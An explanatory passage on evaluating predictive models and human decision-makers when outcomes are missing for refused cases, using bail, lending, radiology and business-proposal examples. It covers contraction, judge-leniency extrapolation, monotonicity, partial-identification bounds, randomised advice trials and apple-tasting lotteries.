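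## What can be learned from decision-makers who take the risk more often?

A lenient judge's record can supply outcomes that are missing from a stricter judge's. If the court assigns cases as if at random, every judge's caseload is a fair sample of the same pool, so the lenient judge's record shows what happens when some of the people a stricter judge would have jailed are released. This works even if the judges saw things that the file leaves out, because the outcomes are observed.

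### Contraction

Contraction, the method in *The Selective Labels Problem*, uses this idea to test a predictive model:

1. Find the most lenient decision-maker and take all the cases assigned to that person.
2. Rank the accepted cases by the risk the model gives them.
3. Remove the riskiest ones until the share of assigned cases still accepted equals the model's target acceptance rate.
4. Count the failures among the cases that remain, and divide by the number of assigned cases.

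Suppose the most lenient judge in a city hears 1,000 cases and releases 900 defendants, of whom 90 fail to appear in court. To test the model at a release rate of 80%, the analyst removes the 100 released defendants with the highest predicted risk. If 40 of those failed to appear, then 50 of the remaining 800 did too, which is 5% of the 1,000 cases. The table compares this result with those of stricter judges who each heard 1,000 similar cases.

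| Release rate | Failures, human judge | Failures, contraction |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | No such judge | Unknown |
| 90% | 90 | 90 |
| 80% | 68 | 50 |
| 70% | 56 | 32 |

The first row shows the method's limit. A model that released 950 people would have to release at least 50 of the 100 that even the lenient judge jailed, and their outcomes after release were never observed. If the most lenient judge released only half of all defendants, contraction couldn't test any release rate above 50%.

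The figure of 50 failures is for a policy in which the lenient judge decides first and the model then jails another 100 people. The analyst may have in mind a slightly different policy, in which the model decides alone. That model might release 60 of the people this judge jailed and jail 160 of those she released. Suppose 38 of the 740 people whom both would release failed to appear. The model's total would then be between 38 and 98, because we don't know how many of the other 60 would have failed to appear. Contraction's estimate of 50 is right for the model alone only if 12 of them would have. Contraction is therefore more reliable when the model and the lenient judge mostly agree about whom to jail.

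Using one person's cases also makes the estimate imprecise. With 50 failures in 1,000 cases, a 95% interval for the failure rate runs from 3.7% to 6.5%. With 5 failures in 100 cases, it runs from 1.6% to 11.3%. When caseloads are small, the judge who looks most lenient may also have been assigned low-risk defendants by chance. Pooling cases from several lenient judges reduces both problems, though it usually lowers the highest release rate the analyst can test.

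Pooling can't help with the cases that every expert refuses, which are the ones De-Arteaga and colleagues are concerned about. A model could be badly wrong about those cases and still pass the test.

### Modelling the judges

Another approach is to build one statistical model of all the judges. The model assumes that each defendant has some unrecorded quality that affects both the judges' decisions and the outcome, and that each judge has their own threshold for release. The analyst fits the model to every decision and every known outcome, then uses it to predict the missing outcomes.

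The identity of the decision-maker who refused a case is evidence about the case's risk. Suppose two judges each jail a defendant, and the defendants' files are identical. The first judge releases 90% of defendants and the second releases 50%. The first judge's defendant probably made a worse impression, so the model gives that person a higher risk. This is close to Heckman's model, with the judge's identity as the recorded variable that affects release but not the outcome.

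The model can make predictions for release rates that no judge has reached, and its estimates tend to vary less than contraction's because it uses every judge's cases. But those predictions depend on assumptions about how the unrecorded quality is distributed and how judges respond to it. If judges look for different things, a single unrecorded quality may describe them badly.

### Bail decisions in New York

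Kleinberg and colleagues applied contraction to New York City's bail judges. They used data on about 758,000 defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013, trained a model to predict who would fail to appear in court, and tested it on cases left out of the training data. To get large enough caseloads, they sorted judges into five groups by leniency. The most lenient group released about 83% of defendants.

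The second most lenient group of judges jailed 6.6 percentage points more defendants than the first, and its defendants had 9.9% fewer failures to appear. Starting from the most lenient group's releases, the model could have achieved the same reduction by jailing 2.8 points more. Jailing the full 6.6 points more would have reduced failures by 20.1%, about twice the judges' reduction. These results use observed outcomes, because the most lenient judges had released every defendant the model would have jailed.

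The study's best-known figures come from a simulation in which the model chose whom to release from among all defendants. Kleinberg and colleagues estimate that the model could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. ("Crime" here mainly means failure to appear.) Judges had jailed some of the people the model would release, so the researchers estimated those people's outcomes from released defendants with similar records. Both figures therefore depend on the missing-at-random assumption holding at least approximately, so the contraction results are stronger evidence that the model ranks defendants better than the judges do. The researchers found similar results in a national dataset.

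*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail judges who could overrule an algorithm's recommendation. It developed another method based on differences between judges and found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. This supports the view that most bail judges' private impressions add little.

All these studies treat bail as a choice between release and jail, and Kleinberg and colleagues left out bail amounts for simplicity. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that in practice a judge decides whether to set bail and how much, and the defendant then pays or doesn't. A judge's measured leniency may therefore depend partly on how many defendants could afford the bail she set. A court that wanted to follow the model would also have to decide how to ensure that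 defendants recommended for release actually got out.

### Extrapolating to a judge who releases everyone

Contraction can test only release rates that some judge has reached. Observing how all defendants behave when released would require a judge who released everyone. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, call this hypothetical judge "supremely lenient". Since no such judge exists, they plotted each real judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the defendants that judge released, then extended the trend to a release rate of 100%.

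The study used 595,186 cases heard by 268 New York judges, each of whom had at least 100 cases. The city rotates judges between courtrooms and shifts, so the study compared judges who worked in the same courtroom on the same shift, weekday and month. Misconduct meant either missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime.

They needed the overall misconduct rate to measure discrimination. After adjusting for court and time, the release rate was 6.8 percentage points higher for white defendants than for Black defendants. Some of this gap might reflect differences in risk that the judges noticed but the file doesn't record. A researcher who knows the average risk of each group can work out how often judges released white and Black defendants who would have behaved the same way. The table shows the results for three ways of extending the trend.

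| Trend | Misconduct if all released, white | Misconduct if all released, Black | Release gap between equally risky defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 33.8% | 40.0% | 5.4 points |
| Quadratic curve | 31.9% | 39.4% | 5.4 points |
| Local line, fitted mainly to lenient judges | 34.6% | 43.6% | 4.2 points |

The choice of trend changes the estimates in the table only slightly, but it changes the implied misconduct rate among jailed defendants much more, because all of the uncertainty concerns them. For example, the estimates of 39.4% and 43.6% imply that about 53% and 67%, respectively, of the jailed Black defendants would have committed misconduct if released.

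The finding of discrimination depends less on the choice of trend. Under all three, unequal treatment of equally risky people accounts for more than 60% of the release gap. If the local-line estimate for white defendants is right, the misconduct rate of Black defendants would have to be 51.6% for the unequal treatment to disappear on average, which is close to the highest value the data allow.

*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020), a second study of the same cases, used the method to examine a model similar to Kleinberg and colleagues'. When set to release as many people as the judges did, the model recommended release for white defendants 7.9 percentage points more often than for equally risky Black defendants, although it had no data on race. The judges' own gap, estimated by the same kind of extrapolation, was 4.2 points. This is compatible with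 Kleinberg and colleagues' finding that a model could reduce both crime and racial disparities, because a model that could be set up to reduce disparities won't necessarily do so when its only task is to predict risk.

The second study also measured how much the missing outcomes mattered. Using only released defendants would have lowered the estimate of the model's gap by 1.2 points. Selective labels therefore caused only a small error in this case, but the researchers couldn't have known that without estimating the outcomes of the jailed defendants.

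### Where the shape comes from

Whether the trend is straight or curved depends on how judges' skill varies with their leniency. Arnold and colleagues show this with a simple model. Let μ be the misconduct rate if everyone were released, and κ the judge's release rate. Let λ be the judge's skill, measured as the difference in misconduct between the people she considers most and least risky. The misconduct rate among the people she releases is then

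μ + λ(κ − 1)/2.

When κ is 1, the second term disappears and the answer is μ, however skilled the judge is. For judges who release fewer people, skill matters. Suppose μ is 35%, and the more lenient judges are also the less skilled ones:

| Release rate | Skill (λ) | Misconduct among those released |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.6 | 26% |
| 80% | 0.4 | 31% |
| 90% | 0.2 | 34% |

A quadratic curve through these points reaches the correct value of 35% at full release, while the best straight line reaches about 38%. Of every 1,000 defendants, the most lenient judge jails 100 and releases 900, of whom 306 commit misconduct. The curve implies that 44 of the 100 she jails would have committed misconduct if released, while the line implies 77. If all three judges had the same skill, the points would lie on a straight line and both methods would give 35%. If skill varied with leniency in a more complicated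 way, neither method would be right.

A researcher can partly check the shape of the trend. Arnold and colleagues used the recorded facts to predict misconduct for every defendant, jailed or not. They then treated these predictions as known only for released defendants, extended the trend to a 100% release rate, and compared the result with the true average prediction. All three trends came close, although the 95% interval for the local line narrowly missed the true average for white defendants. The check is reassuring about recorded facts, but it can't test whether the trend is right for information that judges saw but that wasn't recorded.

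Extrapolating to a 100% release rate also requires assuming that the trend among other defendants holds in cases such as murder, kidnapping and arson, where judges almost always refuse bail. These were only about 0.8% of the sample. The researchers adjusted release rates upward for judges in courtrooms with riskier defendants, assuming that a courtroom affects every judge's rate equally. If it doesn't, some of the judges who appear to release over 90% of defendants may actually release fewer.

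### When decision-makers differ in skill

Radiology is one example of how leniency and skill can be confused. A radiologist who sees no pneumonia on a chest X-ray sends the patient home untreated, and a patient who is ill will often come back worse. "No pneumonia" is therefore the risky action, and missed cases can be discovered.

*Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* (Mungan, 2026) describes a study by the economists Chan, Gentzkow and Yu in which radiologists who gave more false diagnoses of pneumonia also missed more real cases. The radiologists must have differed in skill, because if they had differed only in caution, those who diagnosed pneumonia more often would have missed fewer cases.

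Suppose 10 in every 100 patients have pneumonia. A good radiologist finds 9 of them and wrongly diagnoses one healthy patient, for 10 diagnoses. A poor one finds 7 and wrongly diagnoses 6, for 13 diagnoses. The poor radiologist makes three more diagnoses but misses two more cases, because he is less skilled. Someone who assumed the two differed only in caution would wrongly conclude that the extra diagnoses led to the extra missed cases. Telling the poor radiologist to diagnose fewer people would probably make things worse.

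The difference may come from effort rather than talent. Mungan also mentions a model in which some decision-makers care more about avoiding errors and work harder on each case. A firm might see the same pattern among its managers if the manager who launches the most proposals reads them least carefully.

### Would the lenient judge release everyone the strict one does?

The main objection to comparing judges is that they differ in skill. Many comparisons assume *monotonicity*, meaning that a lenient judge would release everyone a stricter judge would, plus some others. In the earlier example, one judge released 800 of 1,000 people with 68 failures, and another released 900 with 90 failures. Under monotonicity, the extra 100 people account for the extra 22 failures, so people on the borderline between the two judges fail 22% of the time.

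But suppose the lenient judge would jail 50 people the strict judge would release, and release 150 people the strict judge would jail. If 3 of the 50 and 25 of the 150 would fail, the difference in failures is still 22. The true failure rate among the people only the lenient judge would release is then 17%, and no one could detect the mistake from the two totals.

Larger violations can reverse a conclusion. Economists often estimate how a decision affects people later by comparing judges, an approach known as the judges design. They divide the difference in later outcomes between two judges' cases by the difference in how often those judges made the decision. Mungan gives an example in which three judges decide whether defendants are liable for negligence, and 60% of the defendants were in fact negligent.

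| Judge | Negligent defendants found liable | Careful defendants found liable | All found liable | Negligent in future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 5% | 59% | 52.2% |
| 2 | 70% | 30% | 54% | 53.2% |
| 3 | 55% | 45% | 51% | 53.8% |

In the example, being found liable has no effect on negligent people but raises careful people's chance of future negligence from 10% to 20%. Judge 1 finds 5 percentage points more people liable than Judge 2, yet future negligence is 1 point lower in Judge 1's cases. Dividing the 1-point drop by the 5-point increase suggests that each finding of liability *reduces* the chance of future negligence by 20 points. The estimate is wrong because Judge 1 is more accurate, finding more of the negligent people liable and fewer of the careful ones.

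Mungan proves that this kind of violation is to be expected if evidence of guilt and evidence of innocence are equally informative and judges have no strong presumption, meaning that without any evidence they would be nearly indifferent between the two decisions. Each judge then makes both kinds of error equally often, so a better judge makes fewer of both. If most defendants are guilty, the better judges find more people guilty, so innocent people are safer with the judges who look harsher. The reverse happens if most are innocent.

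### Weaker conditions and tests

Researchers have responded in part with a weaker assumption, *average monotonicity*. It allows two judges to disagree about particular people in either direction, and requires only that each person's chance of a given decision rise, on average, with the judge's overall tendency to make it. Under this assumption, the judges design still gives a properly weighted average of the effects on individuals. But Mungan's example violates even this condition, because the judges who find more people liable are less likely to find careful defendants liable.

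Average monotonicity is hard to test because each defendant usually sees only one judge. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu could test it because missed diagnoses were observable, but a court can't observe how many of the people it jailed would have come back to court. They also tested it on groups of patients, while the condition has to hold for every individual.

Panels of judges who all vote on the same case provide more direct evidence. Mungan describes a study of such panels in which about 4% to 11% of cases may have violated average monotonicity. Its author argued that these violations would seldom cause large errors. Mungan is more cautious, because judges may vote differently on a panel than alone, and because the size of the error depends on how much the effects vary between people. The panels also decided criminal cases, where a shared presumption of innocence may make violations less common.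 In Mungan's analysis, monotonicity is more plausible when judges' presumptions differ greatly in strength, since differences in their decisions may then reflect their thresholds more than their skill.

How serious the objection is depends on the method. Contraction doesn't assume monotonicity when it measures what happens if the model jails more of the people a lenient judge released, because all of those outcomes are recorded. If that judge chose badly, the two-stage policy inherits her mistakes. Arnold and colleagues' extrapolation doesn't assume monotonicity either, since their formula allows judges to rank defendants differently. But it must use the right shape of trend, which depends on how skill and leniency are related. The objection is most serious for the comparison of borderline cases, which relies entirely on the two judges agreeing about who is riskier.

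Unlike most courts, a firm with several managers can ask two of them to write down what they would do with a proposal before it draws lots to choose who decides. Suppose the cautious manager would launch 60 of 100 proposals and the bold one 80. If the bold manager's list includes nearly all of the cautious one's 60, the firm can reasonably treat the 20 or so that only the bold manager would launch as borderline and learn from their results. If it includes only 48, the overlap expected by chance, the managers are not applying different cutoffs to the same ranking, and the firm should not assume that they are.

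## What can be concluded without guessing the missing outcomes?

Filling in missing outcomes requires an assumption about the refused cases, and extrapolating from lenient judges requires an assumption about the shape of a trend. In 1989 the economist Charles Manski took a more cautious approach and reported worst-case bounds, like those given earlier for bail. An analyst can then add assumptions one at a time and see how much each narrows the range.

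For the 1,000 proposals, such bounds put the share of good proposals between 54% and 94%. This range is 40 points wide because the firm stopped 40% of proposals. Without any assumptions, a lender can therefore learn a lot if it refuses 5% of applicants but very little if it refuses two-thirds.

Random assignment narrows the range. Suppose the firm randomly assigns another 1,000 proposals to a bolder manager, who launches 800 and has 620 successes and 180 failures. Between 620 and 820 of her proposals were therefore good. Apart from sampling error, the same limits apply to the first 1,000, because random assignment made the two batches alike. The first batch had 540 successes, so between 80 and 280 of its 400 stopped proposals would have succeeded. This calculation doesn't assume that the two managers agree about which proposals are riskier, or that a trend continues. But the net gain from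 obeying "stop" could still be anything from −160 to +240 units, so we can't tell whether it made money.

### Limiting how different the refused cases can be

Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, let the analyst choose an assumption between Manski's worst case and missing-at-random. The analyst specifies Γ (gamma), the probability that a refused case fails divided by the probability that an accepted case with the same record fails. Setting Γ to 1 assumes that outcomes are missing at random, while allowing it to take any value gives the worst-case bounds.

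Suppose a manager believes the 400 stopped proposals would have failed at least as often as the launched ones, but no more than three times as often. The launched ones failed 10% of the time, so the manager concludes that between 40 and 120 of the stopped ones would have failed, and that obeying "stop" lost between 160 and 320 units. The manager would therefore fire the adviser. That would be a mistake, because the stopped proposals would actually have failed 60% of the time, six times as often as the launched ones, and obeying "stop" gained 80 units. The manager could not have learned from the data that the limit of three was too low.

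It is safer to ask how large Γ would have to be to change the conclusion. Obeying "stop" made money if more than half of the stopped proposals would have failed, which requires Γ to be above 5. Someone who knows the business can then judge whether an adviser could plausibly be that good at spotting failures.

Other methods limit how strongly unrecorded information affected the decision. *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018), for example, studies bail by adding an unrecorded factor that influences both the judge's decision and the defendant's behaviour. Rambachan and colleagues prefer to limit the outcomes directly, because it is hard to reason about what swayed a person's past decisions. It is harder still with loans, where the bank decides whether to offer one and the applicant decides whether to accept.

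One study used data on 372,346 personal loan applications to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. About a third led to a loan, and 2% of those borrowers defaulted within five months. Without assumptions about the other applicants, the default rate if everyone had borrowed could be anywhere from 0.7% to 67%. If the other applicants were on average between one and two times as likely to default as the borrowers, it would be between 2% and 3.3%.

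The researchers set the limit separately for each kind of applicant, which changes how a cautious lender should rank them. Suppose two kinds of applicant both default 2% of the time when they get a loan, but 90% of the first kind get one and only 10% of the second. With Γ at its maximum of 2, the default rate across all applicants of each kind is 2.2% for the first and 3.8% for the second, because far fewer of the second kind's outcomes are known. If the bank lent only to the safest third of applicants, switching from an ordinary credit score to one that allows for this uncertainty would change the decision for 10.1% of all applicants.

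Rambachan and colleagues also checked whether an ordinary score was less accurate for poorer applicants. If outcomes were missing at random, its average squared error would be 24% higher for applicants with below-median incomes. The gap would disappear only if applicants without a loan were at least 1.69 times as likely to default as similar borrowers. However, the score's AUC was slightly higher for the poorer group (0.616 against 0.603), so the choice of accuracy measure mattered at least as much as the missing outcomes.

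The researchers assumed throughout that applicants without a loan were no safer than similar borrowers. This assumption is questionable for people who turned down the bank's offer because a rival offered better terms.

### Mistakes that private information can't excuse

Bounds can also show that a decision-maker is making mistakes. A judge who disagrees with a predictive model may have seen something that isn't in the file, or may care more than the model's designers about keeping people out of jail. In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Rambachan (2024) developed a test for such mistakes that allows for both possibilities.

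A judge who accurately predicts defendants' risk of missing court will jail those whose risk is above some level and release those below it. The risk in any group she releases must average below that level, and the risk in any group she jails must average above it, whatever she noticed in the courtroom. If some group she released missed court more often than some group she jailed would have, no such level exists.

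Suppose a judge hears 1,000 defendants who have never missed a court date. She releases 800, of whom 80 fail to appear, and jails 200. More lenient judges hear 1,000 similar defendants and release 950, of whom 100 fail to appear. Even if all 50 they jailed would have failed to appear, the total would be at most 150 in every 1,000 such defendants. At most 70 of the 200 she jailed, or 35%, would therefore have failed to appear. She also releases 200 people who have missed several court dates, and 90 of them (45%) fail to appear.

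She could do better without any new information. Jailing 20 of the released repeat absentees, chosen at random, would prevent nine failures on average. Releasing 20 of those jailed from the first group, also at random, would add at most seven. The number of people in jail would stay the same.

The test requires the analyst to say which recorded facts may affect how much the judge minds jailing someone. If she may be more lenient towards young people, the analyst compares young defendants only with each other. Rambachan proves that some such restriction is necessary, because if every recorded fact could affect her preferences, some set of preferences could explain almost any pattern of decisions. The analyst also needs bounds on the missing outcomes, because without them he could not rule out that all 200 people she jailed would have failed if released.

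*Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) reports results for the 25 judges who heard the most cases between 2008 and 2013, 243,118 in total. The researchers sorted defendants into ten bands of predicted risk and used the most lenient judges' cases to put bounds on the missing outcomes. At least 20% of the judges failed the test, whether the researchers assumed that no recorded facts affected judges' preferences or allowed those preferences to depend on race, on race and age, or on race and whether the charge was a felony. The judges who failed treated the safest and riskiest defendants too much alike.

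The other judges may have made mistakes that the bounds were too wide to reveal. A judge could also fail the test without mispredicting anything. If she is reluctant to jail people with certain family circumstances that the file doesn't record, and those people miss court more often, her leniency will look like a mistake.

Kleinberg and colleagues compared a model with all the judges together, which required assuming that judges share the same preferences and the same kind of private information. Rambachan tested each judge separately, so his evidence of mistakes rests on weaker assumptions. His results also support using algorithms for some cases rather than all of them. Assuming the least favourable missing outcomes, letting an algorithm decide only the highest-risk and lowest-risk cases for judges who failed the test never made results worse, and improved them by up to 20%. Under the same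 assumption, replacing those judges entirely made results up to 25% worse under some views of how bad jail is compared with a missed court date. This doesn't prove that full replacement would do harm, because the true missing outcomes may be more favourable.

### An improvement that holds whatever the missing outcomes are

Sometimes a new rule is better than the current one whatever the missing outcomes are. Suppose a lender's current rule and a proposed one disagree about 300 applicants. Loan officers happened to lend to 200 of them, and the new rule was right about 160 of those and the current rule about 40. The other 100 never got a loan, so their outcomes are unknown. In the worst case for the new rule, the current rule was right about all 100. The new rule would then be right 160 times and the current one 140 times, so switching is an improvement. If the new rule had been right about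 only 140 of the 200, the current rule would be ahead in the worst case, and the lender couldn't be sure that switching was an improvement.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* uses this idea to compare a current rule with all possible alternatives on accuracy and fairness. It measures accuracy by the error rate in each of two groups, such as men and women, and fairness by the gap between the groups' acceptance rates. A rule is on the "frontier" if no other rule improves one of these three numbers without worsening another. This comparison matters legally in the United States, where an employer may have to replace a selection procedure if a less discriminatory one would serve its legitimate interests equally well.

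To test the current rule, the analyst assumes that it was right about every case with a missing outcome. If the rule still isn't on the frontier, it can't be on the frontier whatever the missing outcomes are. The paper proves that, in that case, a single replacement reduces errors in both groups for every possible set of missing outcomes, without widening the gap in acceptance rates.

The proof requires every kind of case to have some recorded successes and failures, so it doesn't cover cases that humans always refuse. It also relies on a definition of fairness that depends only on decisions, which the lender can observe. A definition that required a rule to wrongly refuse good borrowers equally often in both groups would depend on the missing outcomes. The October 2026 draft doesn't yet apply the method to real data. In *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective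 Labels* (2021), Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova looked for fairer models among those with similar accuracy, but they assumed no unobserved confounding.

### Randomising which cases come with advice

A firm or court that can run an experiment can get an exact answer to the narrower question of whether people decide better with advice than without it. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) show in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* that randomly choosing which cases come with advice is enough. Humans still make every decision, so nobody has to release a defendant or grant a loan against their own judgement.

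Suppose judges hear 2,000 cases, and a random half come with a recommendation.

| | Without advice | With advice | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released and appeared in court | 600 | 570 | −30 |
| Released and failed to appear | 100 | 80 | −20 |
| Detained | 300 | 350 | +50 |

We can observe directly that the advice prevented 20 failures. The judges also detained 50 more people. Some of those detentions may have been needless, meaning the person would have appeared in court if released, but nobody can observe which ones.

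Let *G* be the number of people in each group who would appear if released. Random assignment makes *G* the same in both groups, apart from chance. Everyone counted in *G* was either released and appeared, or needlessly detained. There were therefore *G* − 600 needless detentions without advice and *G* − 570 with it. Subtracting one from the other gives

(*G* − 570) − (*G* − 600) = 30.

*G* could be anything from 600 to 900, so the number of needless detentions without advice could be anything from 0 to 300. But the advice added 30 whatever the value of *G*, because *G* cancels out.

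Whether the advice helped depends on how bad a needless detention is compared with a failure to appear. If a failure counts as 1 and a needless detention as ℓ, then

change in total harm = −20 + 30ℓ.

The advice was worthwhile if a needless detention is less than two-thirds as bad as a failure. The failure rate among released defendants fell from 14.3% to 12.3%, which on its own makes the advice look like an improvement, even though the judges made ten more mistakes in total.

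D'Amour points out that many organisations already track the only two numbers the formula needs, which are how often people take the risky action and how often they take it and it fails. Writing the formula in terms of mistakes is useful because the two kinds of mistake often hurt different people. In lending, defaults hurt the lender, while needless refusals hurt the applicant and never appear in the lender's accounts.

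The subtraction removes the problem of missing outcomes, but not ordinary sampling error. With 1,000 cases in each group, the 95% margin of error is about 25 for the change in failures and 43 for the change in needless detentions, so both changes in the example could be due to chance. With ten times as many cases and the same percentages, both changes would be clearly distinguishable from chance.

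The experiment also measures how the advice changes decisions, which is different from how good the advice is. If judges ignore an excellent adviser, the effect will be zero. Knowing that effect may still be more useful to a manager deciding whether to keep paying for advice.

### What a system would do on its own

The same experiment can't measure exactly how well an algorithm would decide without a human, since the algorithm might release people the judges detained.

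Suppose an algorithm would release 700 people in each group of 1,000. The judges released most of the same people, with these results:

| The 700 people the algorithm would release | Judges without advice | Judges with advice |
|---|---|---|
| Released and appeared | 490 | 515 |
| Released and failed to appear | 60 | 55 |
| Detained, so unknown | 150 | 130 |

From the cases without advice alone, the analyst can conclude that the algorithm would have between 60 and 210 failures. From the cases with advice alone, the range is 55 to 185. Since the two groups are alike, the analyst can combine the larger count of failures from the first with the larger count of appearances from the second. Of the 700 cases, at least 60 would fail and at least 515 would appear, so the algorithm would have between 60 and 185 failures. This leaves 125 cases unknown, compared with 150 and 130 when the groups are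 used separately.

The analyst can't go further by adding the 490 and 515 appearances together, because they may largely involve the same kinds of people. Each defendant appears before a judge only once, either with advice or without, so nobody knows which defendants the judges would have released either way. D'Amour notes that combining the groups can still give tighter limits than contraction, which uses only the more lenient group.

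Judges without advice also released 700 people and had 100 failures. The algorithm could therefore have anything from 40 fewer failures to 85 more. Because it releases the same number of people, each extra failure also means one more needless detention, so its total number of mistakes could be anywhere from 80 lower to 170 higher. When both kinds of mistake count equally, the width of this range is twice the number of unknown cases. With a single group, the general formula is

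width = (1 + ℓ) × (share of cases the algorithm would accept and humans refused).

The range is therefore especially wide for an algorithm built to expand credit, because it would lend to many people the loan officers refused.

### A trial of bail recommendations

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied these methods to a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The advice came from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses a defendant's age and criminal history to score the risks of failing to appear, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation for either cash bail or a "signature bond", which releases the defendant without a deposit. The researchers analysed interim data on 1,891 first-arrest cases, about 40% of those in the trial. The judge received the recommendation in a randomly selected half of the cases.

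The judge imposed a signature bond in 705 of 943 cases without the recommendation and 705 of 948 with it, or about 75% in both groups. Seeing the recommendation raised the judge's agreement with it by 5.6 percentage points, to about 75%, but had no statistically significant effect on needless cash bail, on misconduct after a signature bond, or on total mistakes. With groups of this size, the trial could have missed a small improvement. The researchers also looked for the best rule for when to show the recommendation, and found that showing it only for defendants with high scores would reduce mistakes by about one percentage point.

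They then estimated what would happen if the PSA made the decisions. In the group without advice, the PSA recommended cash bail for 36.5% of defendants, while the judge imposed it on 25.2%. Cases where the judge imposed cash bail but the PSA favoured a signature bond made up only 9.4% of that group, so there were few unknown cases. The PSA would have imposed clearly more needless cash bail for every kind of misconduct they considered. For new violent crime, it would also have made more mistakes in total. For failure to appear, the judge was clearly better only if a needless cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed court date.

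These results may reflect how strict the recommendation was more than how well the PSA ranks defendants. Only 5% of the cases led to a new violent crime, so almost any rule that imposes more cash bail will make more mistakes by that measure. The same scores with a higher cutoff might have done better. Strictness may also help explain why the trial seems less favourable to algorithms than Kleinberg and colleagues' study, which compared a model with judges at equal release rates. That model was also trained on far more data about each defendant.

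Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked Llama 3, a language model from 2024, to decide each case from the same facts as the PSA. It too would have imposed more needless cash bail than the judge. The result is a poor guide to current models, which are much more capable, but it shows that one trial can be used to evaluate systems that were not part of it.

### What can make the subtraction wrong

The subtraction assumes, as described earlier, that a case's outcome depends only on the decision it received. Advice would break this assumption if a judge told a defendant about a high risk score and the defendant then took more care to come to court. Similarly, a manager who hears "go" from a respected adviser may work harder on the project.

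Suppose advice doesn't change any of a manager's decisions, but the extra effort turns 20 failures into successes. The subtraction would correctly show that the advice prevented 20 failures, but it would also wrongly show that the advice avoided 20 needless refusals, because it counts the 20 extra successes as the result of better selection. A firm can reduce the risk of this error by keeping the advice from the people who carry out the project.

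The method also assumes that one case doesn't affect another. A judge who sees recommendations in half of the cases may start to apply the PSA's criteria in the other half, which would make the advice look less influential than it is. Ben-Michael and colleagues used only first arrests to make such spillovers less likely. The assumption is harder to defend for a manager with a fixed budget, who may have to refuse one proposal because advice led them to launch another.

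Finally, the method judges a decision only by what would happen after the risky action. That is reasonable for loans but less so in Dane County, where some defendants pay cash bail, go free and then miss court anyway. The method counts cash bail as correct for these defendants, although it didn't stop them from missing court. An earlier analysis of the same trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), distinguished people whose misconduct the stricter decision would prevent from those who would offend either way. This distinction is closer to what a court wants to know, but Ben-Michael and colleagues point out that it requires stronger assumptions, because it depends on what each person would do under both decisions.

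## How often should the risky action be taken just to learn?

A firm that obeys every "stop" can put bounds on the value of the advice, but to narrow them much it usually has to launch some of the proposals its adviser rejects. The simplest way is to turn the earlier one-off trial of 40 "stops" into a standing lottery. The firm launches a random 5% of the stopped proposals, or 20 in the example of 1,000 proposals, and otherwise follows the adviser.

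These trials lose money if the adviser is any good. Suppose a success gains one unit and a failure now loses two, so a launch is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above two-thirds. Since 40% of the stopped proposals would succeed, the average trial is worth

0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 2 = −0.8,

and 20 trials lose 16 units. In return, the firm learns the success rate among the "stops" with a standard error of √(0.4 × 0.6 / 20), or 0.11. After 10,000 proposals it has made 200 trials, lost 160 units and cut the standard error to 0.035.

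The first 20 trials may be enough to act on. A typical result would be 8 successes, which gives a rough 95% interval of 19% to 61% for the success rate. That is entirely below two-thirds, so the firm can go on obeying. On average, the lottery loses money only when the advice is worth following. If the adviser had been choosing at random in a business where 90% of proposals are good, about 18 of the 20 trials would have succeeded, for a profit of 14 units, and the firm would have discovered that obeying 400 "stops" was losing it 280 units.

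A lottery can also make an adviser more honest, but 5% may be too low for that. In Camara and Dupuis's model, the expert advised against a product she believed in because nobody would then try it and find out whether her advice was right. If a lottery put some rejected products on sale anyway, people would sometimes discover that her advice was wrong. With the numbers used earlier, she would tell the truth only if the lottery covered at least 31% of the products she advised against.

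A fixed rate also becomes wasteful over time. After 100,000 proposals, the firm would have lost 1,600 units through the 5% lottery to measure a success rate to within about one percentage point, although it would have known enough to act long before then. The lottery rate should therefore be lower when more decisions remain, and the theory of apple tasting shows by how much.

### A lottery that fits the number of cases

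*Apple tasting* (Long, Helmbold and Littlestone, 2000) studies a learner who accepts or refuses cases one at a time and gets feedback only on those it accepts. Accepting a bad case and refusing a good one each count as one mistake. Unlike the Bayesian cutoff, this approach needs no starting beliefs, and its guarantees hold even if an opponent picks the cases. In the simplest version, one rule from a known collection classifies every case correctly, and the learner has to work out which.

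The basic algorithm starts with an ordinary learning method, designed for a world where every case reveals its answer. Suppose that in such a world the method would wrongly accept at most *a* cases and wrongly refuse at most *b*. If there are *T* cases in all, the learner does the following for each one:

1. Ask the method whether to accept the case.
2. If it recommends accepting, accept.
3. If it recommends refusing, accept anyway with probability *p* = √(*b*/*T*).
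4. After accepting, give the method the result. After refusing, leave the method as it was.

Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, give a short proof that this learner makes at most *a* + 2√(*bT*) mistakes on average. The method itself causes at most *a* wrong acceptances, and the lottery adds at most *pT*. When the method is about to refuse a good case, the lottery catches the error with probability *p*. On average, the learner therefore misses 1/*p* − 1 good cases before it catches one and corrects the method. The method needs at most *b* such corrections, so the total is no more than

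*a* + *pT* + *b*/*p*.

A higher *p* wastes more trials, and a lower one leaves errors uncorrected for longer. Setting *p* to √(*b*/*T*) makes the last two terms equal, which gives the smallest total.

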